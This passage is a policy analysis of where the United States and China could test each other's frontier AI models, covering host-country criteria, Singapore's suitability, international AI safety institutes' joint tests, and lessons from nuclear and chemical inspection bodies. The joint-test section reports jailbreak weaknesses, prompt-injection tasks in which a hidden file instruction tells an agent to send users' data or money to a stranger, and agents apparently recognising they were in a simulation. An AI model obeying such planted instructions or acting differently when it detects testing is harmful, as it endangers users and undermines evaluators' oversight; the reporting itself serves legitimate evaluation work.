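The institute could survive a spying scandal because it held little worth stealing. A test centre would have to hold secrets, so an unproven allegation against one employee might be enough for a government to withdraw its country's model. Private donors could not replace that government, since only the government can permit the company to send another model. The United States still leaves international bodies that it helped to found. Science Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* reports the country's withdrawal from a centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats from states such as Russia and China.

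### The leverage that great powers keep

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government ordered the company by letter on June 12 to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

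The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

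The legal basis is also unsettled. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, explains that the government relied on export-control law, although a model running on American servers never leaves the country when a foreigner uses it. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, but that would be little help to a neutral host, because a test can be over before a court rules.

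European governments had long discussed such a cut-off as a hypothetical "kill switch". Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that Washington has now effectively used it for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes this as a significant step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

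If testers in a neutral country had been querying one of these models remotely, their test would have ended that evening. If the weights had been on a machine in that country, the machine would have kept running, but Anthropic could not lawfully have let foreign staff continue without a licence. The host would then have had to choose between its agreement with the checking side and a demand from Washington. A government could also use such an order to stop a test that was going badly. The agreement could discourage this by counting any test the sending side cuts short as a failure.

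The United States can also use chips to put pressure on a host. American companies design most of the advanced chips that a test would use, and the US government decides where they may go. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned of the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese models, which a neutral centre would have to do. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, risked breaking American export controls. A threat to withhold chips matters more when a host is building or expanding its centre, because a host that already owns its machines can finish a test that takes a few weeks.

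Washington probably gains less leverage from controlling access to models than from controlling access to chips. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so a host that loses an American model can turn to a Chinese one. The host would then depend less on Washington but more on Beijing, which can also restrict trade and the supply of minerals. A small state cannot remove this leverage by declaring itself neutral.

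### Tests for a host, with two candidates

These six questions apply to any country that offers to host a test:

1. Does a law or treaty, in force before the model arrives, stop the host's police and courts from searching, copying or seizing it?
2. Does the law forbid the host's own intelligence service to spy on the centre or help others do so, and can somebody outside the service check?
3. Can anyone under either rival's law change the software, read the data or cut off the service from outside?
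4. Can both sides' engineers enter, inspect and leave on equal terms, without fear of extradition?
5. Could the host finish a test if one power threatened its chips, cloud services or trade?
6. If a power walks out, has the host already agreed what happens to the model and the unfinished result?

Switzerland does well on diplomacy. American and Chinese negotiators held trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, and the city is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027. The country also has a large public supercomputer, Alps in Lugano, so a test there could run without an American cloud company, though the chips come from Nvidia. On the second question, the law that the parliamentary committee described in 2020 would not be enough, and Switzerland would need a specific ban covering the centre. Switzerland has an extradition treaty with the United States but none with China. Its exports also make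 it vulnerable to American pressure. Washington imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed to cut it to 15% that November, in a deal that included large Swiss investments in America.

The United Arab Emirates is non-aligned and trades heavily with both powers, but its AI industry depends on American permission. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company, in 2024, after G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to American security and reporting requirements. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether those requirements would let Washington see what ran on the machines. The Emirates have an extradition treaty with China but not with the United States, the reverse of Switzerland's position. Their government could grant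 a centre immunity quickly but could probably withdraw it just as fast. Emirati intelligence work would also worry both sides. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel settled US charges over hacking they did for an Emirati company on the Emirati government's behalf.

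## Singapore as a possible host

Singapore has twice brought American and Chinese AI researchers together to agree on research priorities, and its AI safety institute has tested models jointly with institutes from other countries. Singapore is on good terms with both powers and has no frontier model of its own. But it belongs to an American-led AI coalition, and exporters need American permission to send it advanced chips, so a Chinese company could doubt that its model would be safe there.

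### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on April 26, 2025, to work out which problems AI safety researchers should tackle first. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out what they agreed on. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory attended. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their employers or governments.

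It covers three areas of research: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy ones, and controlling them once they are in use. It leaves out policy, so it doesn't discuss where rivals might test each other's models, but a short passage on secure evaluation describes what such a test would need. Ideally, the evaluator could not directly access the model's weights, and the developer could not know which evaluations the evaluator ran. This "double-blindness", as Song and colleagues call it, would protect both the weights and the test questions, which no ordinary choice of test site can do. They think that secure methods are possible, but that engineers still have to build them and researchers must work out how much access each kind of evaluation needs.

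They also argue that rivals can share some safety work without losing much, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. They are more cautious about sharing methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, because those methods could be sensitive. A serious test of a rival's model would depend on them.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for digital industries, organised a second meeting in May 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute supported it, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Participants came from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and from Anthropic,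 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Two other contributors work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. Neither edition lists anyone from the US government's testing institute, now called CAISI. The meetings have therefore connected Chinese state researchers with American companies, but apparently not with the American officials who test models.

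The new edition adds preparing society for AI failures and misuse as a fourth research area, along with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It keeps double-blind testing as a goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing secure auditing systems fall short of what people could build. Agreeing on the goal of double-blind testing was fairly easy because nobody had to hand over a model or accept a bad result.

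### The AI safety institute and the joint tests

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre, which works in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The centre is at Nanyang Technological University and has a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page. The grant covers research on many kinds of trust technology besides AI safety. The institute's staff work at a university, but the state pays for their work and IMDA, a state regulator, helps direct it.

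The institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members have run three joint tests, and in 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice for outside evaluators.

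| Joint test | Participants | Models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Second, published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open-weight), and another open-weight model for cybersecurity | Harmful requests of five kinds in 10 languages, and a cybersecurity test |
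| Third, 2025 | The same nine as in the second | One closed-weight and one open-weight model, and two open-source models for cybersecurity | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and two hacking benchmarks |

The three institutes ran the first test mainly to learn how to test together, and they knew that models already scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They found that small differences in method can change the results, as TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports. If American and Chinese teams got different scores for the same model because of a software setting, each might suspect the other of cheating.

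In the second test, Singapore's institute ran the models and the other institutes supplied native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, including Mandarin and Japanese, than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules, and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property. The AI grader was useful for a first pass, but people had to check its work.

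The third test was harder because it involved agents. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the closed model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the open model in 14% to 35%. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so small differences between languages mean little. Some agents also seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. In English this happened at least twice with the closed model and five times with the open one.

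The British institute led the cybersecurity part. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the text the agents could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the practice computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed. An agent could have worked around these faults, but they may have made both models look less capable than they were. A government checking a rival's model would want to rule out such faults before accepting a reassuring score.

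The third test included a closed model, whose weights could not be downloaded. The testers needed only black-box access, so the developer did not have to send them the weights. Singapore had similar access to a closed model in late 2024, when it organised a challenge in which more than 50 people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in Claude and three other models. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the challenge.

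China took part in none of the three joint tests, and the United States only in the first. Most of the questions came from public benchmarks, so the testers had few secret questions to protect. The tests are good evidence that Singapore's staff can organise a test across several countries, adapt it to many languages and find faults in their own methods, but almost no evidence that they could guard an unreleased model from a foreign intelligence service.

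### Why both powers might accept Singapore

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave the clearest statement of Singapore's position on November 21, 2026, at the end of a visit to China. He said he wanted "a place that is open, where technologies from different countries can be showcased" (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). His example was self-driving cars. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. But Wong accepted that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. Closed frontier models are among the most sensitive commercial technologies, so this caveat weakens his statement as support for a test site.

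Singapore has unusually good access to both governments. On the same trip, Wong met President Xi and Premier Li Qiang. Yew reports that Wong and Li welcomed an exercise in which IMDA and CAICT compared their countries' AI governance frameworks point by point. Singapore has also compared its own AI testing framework with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These comparisons are mainly meant to save companies from proving the same thing twice, but they could also help in a test between rivals, because officials who know both the Chinese and US frameworks could spot where the two sides use the same word differently.

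Singapore is also trying to influence how other countries test AI. In April 2026 it proposed an international standard for testing generative AI systems, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The standard covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. American and Chinese experts attended the Singapore meeting that considered it, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports. In May the government announced a programme to accredit private AI testing companies, the first of its kind in Asia according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). A test centre could eventually recruit from these companies, although testers who are good at checking products such as a bank's chatbot may know nothing about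 biological weapons.

Another argument for Singapore is that it has less use for stolen weights than a country with a leading AI company. Its best-known model, SEA-LION, specialises in South-east Asian languages and does not compete with frontier models. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in September that Singapore should concentrate on turning AI into economic and social value rather than accumulating AI capacity. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan compared this to Singapore's growth as a financial centre, where foreign companies operate with confidence despite the small domestic market. Singapore would put that confidence at risk if it leaked a foreign model.

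That is a real incentive, but Switzerland had a similar incentive and its intelligence service still kept the secret of Crypto AG. A government with no use for a model could also trade a copy to an ally for intelligence or weapons.

Singapore would also benefit from honest results, because its banks, port and government offices will use models from both countries. Tan called for credible ways to evaluate models and more consistency in what testers measure, especially for models that could help with cyberattacks or biological research. According to Lee, Singapore has also joined more than 20 countries in backing a call for control of frontier models. Singapore would be exposed to a dangerous model from either power, so it has little reason to test one power's models less strictly unless that power threatens it.

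### Pax Silica and the invitation from Beijing

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Singapore was the only South-east Asian country among the first signatories, which also included Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) quotes the economist Ruben Durante, who called Singapore the kind of "trusted node" Washington was looking for. Membership could give Singapore a voice in joint chip projects and some protection against shortages.

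The coalition's purpose would also trouble a Chinese developer. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times, it aims to push partners towards joint projects and export controls, and eventually to reduce their reliance on adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models. Singapore could therefore be judging the safety of Chinese models while belonging to a group that wants its members to depend less on them. Beijing would be suspicious of a poor result even if the test was fair. Membership would, however, make Singapore easier for Washington to accept as a host.

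Singapore also has military ties to the United States. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) describes Singapore and the Philippines, the two South-east Asian members of Pax Silica, as longtime American security allies. Unlike the Philippines, Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it has let American ships and aircraft use its bases since 1990.

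Pressure on members grew in August 2026, when Reuters saw a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI. The letter told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft did not name China, and the State Department declined to comment. Wong and colleagues recall that in January Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, had said he was not interested in a "purity test". When they wrote in early September, it was still unclear whether Washington would send the letter.

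The letter would not directly forbid a test site, because a test site is not a rival coalition. But if Washington can demand that Singapore choose between memberships, Chinese officials may expect it to make similar demands about a test. The change in tone since January would also worry them, because an agreement on testing might have to last for years.

China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Singapore has been invited to take part. In a parliamentary answer on September 9, MDDI (2026) said the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider engagement with China and other international AI initiatives. It called one-to-one comparisons between initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. The minister also noted that Singapore has a Cyber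 Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China.

Either answer to the invitation could make hosting harder. If Singapore joined WAICO, Washington might treat it as an unreliable partner and restrict its access to American technology. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups by August, and Reuters reported that this had already alarmed Washington. If Singapore declined, it would belong to the American group alone, which would strengthen Beijing's doubts. Delaying the answer keeps both relationships intact for now, but a government that avoids this choice may also be reluctant to build a test centre that would force it to choose.

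### Chips, Megaspeed and American checks

Under the chip rule that Washington issued just before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, exporters need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, as well as to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). They also need one to supply any data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The US government sees a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips will reach China through Singapore.

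A single test wouldn't need many chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, in two ordinary servers, could hold a two-terabyte model with plenty of room for its working data. Singapore could probably find that many already in the country. Running hundreds of attempts at once would take more, and the centre would need new chips as models grew. Chinese officials might fear that Washington would delay an export licence when a test was going badly for an American company, or demand reports on who used the chips.

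American officials would worry about Chinese access to computing power. Helberg told reporters on December 1 that Washington needs to know both where a chip is and "who can use it from the other side of the world". A sealed site would address this concern better than an ordinary data centre if its machines had no network connection, because nobody in China could use them remotely. But a Chinese company would still be running its model on restricted chips, so the site would probably need explicit American approval.

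The Megaspeed case makes that approval harder to get. Investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Straits Times has reported that the company is on a US blacklist. If the allegation is true, the authorities did not stop a large quantity of heavy equipment from leaving the country, and a model copied onto a small drive would be much easier to smuggle. An American developer would reasonably want stronger controls at the test site than Singapore applies to its commercial data centres.

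Singapore has responded by cooperating. Prime Minister Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. Garekar reports that Helberg praised this cooperation and said he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. That makes Singapore more likely to keep getting chips.

A Chinese developer would see the offer differently, because American officials inspecting chips that held a Chinese model might learn what was on the machine or find a chance to tamper with it. Wong's offer was about companies and did not mention test sites, but Chinese negotiators would want any exemption for them in writing. American inspectors could count and examine the chips before the model arrived, leave during the test, and return after the operator had erased everything. Chinese inspectors would need the same rights, because they too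 could suspect that somebody had altered the hardware.

### Convener, host and operator

Singapore has a strong record of hosting international talks. Besides the two meetings on AI safety, it hosted President Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un in 2018. The new channel between Washington and Beijing could use technical support. In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) criticises it as little more than an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical body. Singapore could invite specialists from CAISI and CAICT to discuss test methods without asking either country for a model. It will also chair ASEAN, the association of South-east Asian states, in 2027, which will give it more occasions to bring officials together.

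Singapore is a weaker candidate for host at present. It could probably provide the building, power and security staff, but it has not made the promises that several of the criteria for a host depend on. It would need a law or treaty to protect the model from Singapore's own police, courts and intelligence service. Chinese engineers would also need safe conduct, because Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States.

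Both sides have reasons to worry about espionage in Singapore. In 2013 The Sydney Morning Herald reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Singapore's intelligence service had worked with Australia's to tap an undersea cable between Asia and Europe. Australia shares intelligence with the United States. In July 2025 Singapore said that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. The security company Mandiant has linked the group to China, which denies involvement. Singapore detected the attack and made it public, but an American developer would want to know whether the test site could withstand the same group.

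None of this rules Singapore out. American chip controls would affect almost any host, and friendly relations with Washington may be necessary to get the chips at all. The two powers could first run a test using models whose weights are already public. This would show whether inspectors could enter on equal terms and whether Singapore would resist pressure over the result, without putting secret weights at risk. However, it would provide little evidence of how secure the site would be if it held weights worth stealing.

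Singapore's institute has shown skill in multilingual and agent testing. It has less of a public record in the tests that would matter most to a rival, such as retraining a closed model to remove its refusals or measuring how much the model could help with a biological weapon. The institute also works in a network that includes the United States and excludes China, so Beijing could object to Singaporean staff running a test alone. Singapore could instead provide the site and let a team that both governments had approved run the test.

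The Singaporean government does not appear to have ever offered to test closed models for both powers. The parliamentary answer in September described dialogues and memberships, Tan spoke about common ground on evaluation, and Wong about trying out and deploying foreign technology. An offer would be risky for Singapore while the American chip rule is new, because Singapore would be asking Washington to license chips for a site that ran Chinese models.

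## International bodies as testers

China would be reluctant to accept a test team from Singapore alone, but an international organisation could supply one. Both powers could be members, help choose its director and write its rules together. Three organisations already handle states' secrets under such rules: the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Many of their procedures would suit AI tests, but none of the three has to guard anything as easy to copy as a model's weights.

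### Split samples at the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW, in The Hague, checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors analyse samples on the spot where they can. When they need an outside laboratory, they follow these steps:

1. The inspected state usually takes the sample while the inspectors watch, and it may keep a portion.
2. The inspectors seal the sample and take it to the organisation's own laboratory, recording everyone who handles it.
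3. That laboratory splits the sample and labels the portions with codes, so that outside analysts don't know where they came from.
4. It sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, together with control samples. Some controls contain a known chemical and some contain nothing of interest, which exposes a laboratory that misses things or finds things that aren't there.
5. The laboratories report their findings to the organisation and return whatever they have not used.

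The designated laboratories belong to member states, including the United States and China, and must keep passing proficiency tests. To falsify a result, a laboratory would have to guess which sample was which, and its report would then contradict the other laboratories' reports.

An AI tester would first have to give up sending the object itself to several laboratories. Analysis uses up part of a chemical sample, and the laboratories return the rest. Three laboratories that received a model's weights would each hold a complete copy, which they could keep even after returning the file. If each had the 6% risk of compromise in the earlier invented example, the chance of a compromise at one or more of them would rise to about 17%.

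The operator could instead run the model once, in one place, and send coded transcripts of the model's attempts to American, Chinese and other laboratories for scoring. It could include, as controls, transcripts from a weak model and from one that testers had deliberately trained in the dangerous skill. A laboratory that wanted to mark a rival's model harshly would then risk scoring the controls wrongly. The codes would hide a transcript's source less well than they hide a vial's, because models have recognisable styles. The laboratories would still have to protect the transcripts, because a record of a successful cyberattack is dangerous.

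Control samples can also cause public controversy. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, and the organisation published a summary but gave the chemical's name only to member states. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, BZ, citing confidential information. The OPCW explained that a control sample had contained a chemical used to make BZ. Few people outside the field would have known why the OPCW would deliberately send a laboratory a different substance.

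That same April, Dutch officials expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom they had caught with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch said the men had planned to travel on to the Swiss laboratory. Russia denied that the men were spying. The organisation's rules could not have stopped an attack from a car park, so it depended on the host country's security service, as an AI test centre would.

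### Inspectors and confidential data at the nuclear agency

The IAEA, in Vienna, checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with a state requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to restrict sensitive information to staff who need it. If a state considers design information especially sensitive, the agency can examine it on the state's premises without taking a copy. An AI developer would want the same arrangement for its weights, with inspectors working in the developer's building and leaving with only their findings. But the inspectors would then be relying on the developer's machines and would need a way to check which model those machines were running.

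The agency also proposes each inspector to the state by name, giving their nationality and qualifications. The state can refuse the inspector then or withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct the work, the agency's Board of Governors can take up the matter. The right to refuse inspectors gives a state some protection against a suspected spy, but the state can also use it to remove a good inspector. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group working there.

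Such refusals would weaken an AI testing body more, because few people can both draw out a frontier model's most dangerous abilities and judge whether its answers about pathogens would work, and many of them have worked for American or Chinese companies. If each power could refuse anyone with ties to the other, the remaining team might be politically acceptable but too unskilled to find anything. The two powers could limit the number of refusals, or agree on a large pool of testers and let the operator draw a team from it by lot.

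Of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods, material accounting is the hardest to apply to AI models. Inspectors weigh nuclear material, compare the total with the records and seal containers, so the theft of several kilograms of plutonium leaves a shortage. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. Seals and cameras could show that someone had opened a server, but an inventory of the weights would not reveal a copy.

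### Equal data at the test-ban organisation

The CTBTO, also in Vienna, operates a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, others record sound in the oceans or the atmosphere, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send digitally signed data to a centre in Vienna, which makes the raw measurements and its own analyses available to every state that has signed the treaty. The organisation leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

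The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. In February 2026 Washington accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, replied that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a test explosion at that time. The alleged test might have been too small to detect, so the data could not settle the dispute, but both governments could examine the same record.

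A testing body could usefully copy the rule that everyone receives the result at the same moment. Neither power could then see a bad score early and press the operator to change it. The body could also report only what it measured, such as how often a model completed a practice attack, and let each government draw its own conclusions.

An international testing body could not share everything with its members. Unlike an earthquake's vibrations, which nobody owns, a model's raw transcripts could be used for distillation, and giving them to every member would let well over a hundred governments train their own models on its outputs. Members could have equal access only to the agreed result, and they would have to trust the people who had seen the rest.

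### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was an inspection body that depended on one member's intelligence. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its staff and continued to pay their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane and gave it intelligence. This help made UNSCOM effective, because Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and the UN had no intelligence service of its own.

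From 1996, inspectors also eavesdropped on Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding material from them. UNSCOM's leaders approved this, and Israel and other countries helped. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who ran much of the effort, later said that the United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998 and kept most of the intelligence collected.

In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that, in a separate operation, American intelligence agencies had hidden listening equipment in the relay system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. The equipment let the American technicians who maintained the system collect Iraqi military communications for Washington. American officials confirmed the operation to the newspaper, and UNSCOM apparently had not known about it.

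The main disputes are over what UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, knew and how Washington used the information. Butler denied letting the commission serve as cover for spying. American officials said their cooperation had been aimed at Iraq's weapons. But in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and Ritter and others suspected that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped choose those targets.

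UNSCOM left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq never let it return. Iraq had already stopped cooperating that autumn, so the spying was not the only reason, but the revelations made the commission much harder to defend. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999, but UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left.

The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors directly and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence but get none back. Both rules would suit an AI testing body. It should also own and inspect all its equipment, including network cables and cameras, because the American listening devices were in hardware that the inspectors had good reason to install.

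### Iran's accusations against the nuclear agency

An inspection body can lose a state's trust without any proof of spying. In June 2010 Iran barred two IAEA inspectors, accusing them of writing a false report and revealing its contents too early. The agency replied that it had full confidence in both inspectors and that the report was accurate. After assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, Iranian officials suggested that the killers had obtained information through the agency. To refute that, the agency would have had to show that nobody with access to the scientists' names had ever passed them on. Israel, which Iran blamed for the killings, had other ways to find the scientists.

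The accusations resumed in June 2025, when Iranian media published documents that they said came from Israel and showed secret cooperation between Israel and the agency. Grossi said that the Iranian authorities had obtained confidential agency documents, and that this was incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. Later that month, after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency.

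An AI test centre would face the same difficulty. If a Chinese company released a model that resembled an American one a few months after both had been tested, the American developer might blame the centre. The resemblance could also come from distillation, a theft in California or independent work, and the centre could not search every Chinese server to clear itself. Detailed access records would help it rule out particular employees but could not account for an undiscovered device.

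### Carnegie and Carson's case for secrecy

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson think international bodies can be good places for governments to take secret evidence. Their article *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) starts with a government that has learned from a spy or an intercepted message that another state is breaking a rule. Publishing the evidence could expose the source, so the government may keep quiet and let the violation continue. It could instead give the evidence to an international body that protects secrets well. That body can check the information, use it to direct an inspection and keep the original secret.

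To test this, Carnegie and Carson collected data on when states gave intelligence to the IAEA and examined all known nuclear proliferation cases. They compared the periods before and after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence in the early 1990s. After the change, states shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), adds statistics, interviews and archival research on trade disputes, war crimes and foreign investment.

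The nuclear result is hard to interpret because the agency changed its procedures just after the Cold War ended and inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. Either event could have made governments more willing to share intelligence or discouraged some states from seeking a bomb. The secrecy that Carnegie and Carson study also makes it hard to count how often states share intelligence. Their explanation is still plausible, because governments have an obvious reason not to share intelligence with an organisation that leaks.

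Their argument supports giving an international body secret test questions more than it supports giving it a model's weights. An American agency that submits questions about biological weapons is in much the same position as one that submits intelligence about a reactor. Both choose what to reveal, want the body to act on the information, and can leave out the most sensitive parts. A company that submits its weights has to hand over the whole model, and the rival gets most of the benefit. The chapters on trade and investment are closer to the company's position, since firms in those disputes may have to reveal commercial information about themselves.

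Secrecy also gives influence to whoever supplies the information, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. Starting in 2005, the United States gave the IAEA documents that it said showed Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not examine the originals. A Chinese developer whose model failed an American agency's secret questions could make the same complaint. Both powers could reduce this problem by contributing their own questions and letting a small panel from third countries inspect any that are disputed.

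### Proposals for an AI body with inspectors

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the following month that he was open to the idea. Neither he nor the OpenAI leaders specified where a tested model would be held.

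Other proposals would give inspectors wide access without requiring them to test models. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. Some, such as satellite images and customs records, need no permission from the inspected country, but three need a great deal. Inspectors would visit data centres to check their size and whether their hardware followed the rules, and chip factories to check how many chips they made. At AI companies, they would interview staff, read documents and training records, and possibly review code. Wasil and colleagues accept that states may find such visits intrusive. An inspector who reads a company's training code could learn how to build a better model, even without access to the model's weights.

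The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent UN policy, considers an earlier check, before training begins. A developer would notify its government or a designated international body that it planned to train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for this notice before supplying any. The body would learn who was training a large model and where, but not whether the finished model was dangerous. For more sensitive work, the brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and physically secure together. It also notes that sealed hardware is particularly attractive where no third party has everyone's trust, as is the case between Washington and Beijing.

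In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive body that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Its auditors would check whether a country's regulator enforced the agreed standards, and members would refuse to trade in AI products with countries that failed. Model weights could stay in their home country with testers who already had access to them. But American auditors would have to trust a Chinese regulator's reports about a Chinese company, and Chinese auditors would have the same problem with CAISI. The proposal is therefore better suited to ordinary commercial safety than to a model that one government suspects the other of hiding.

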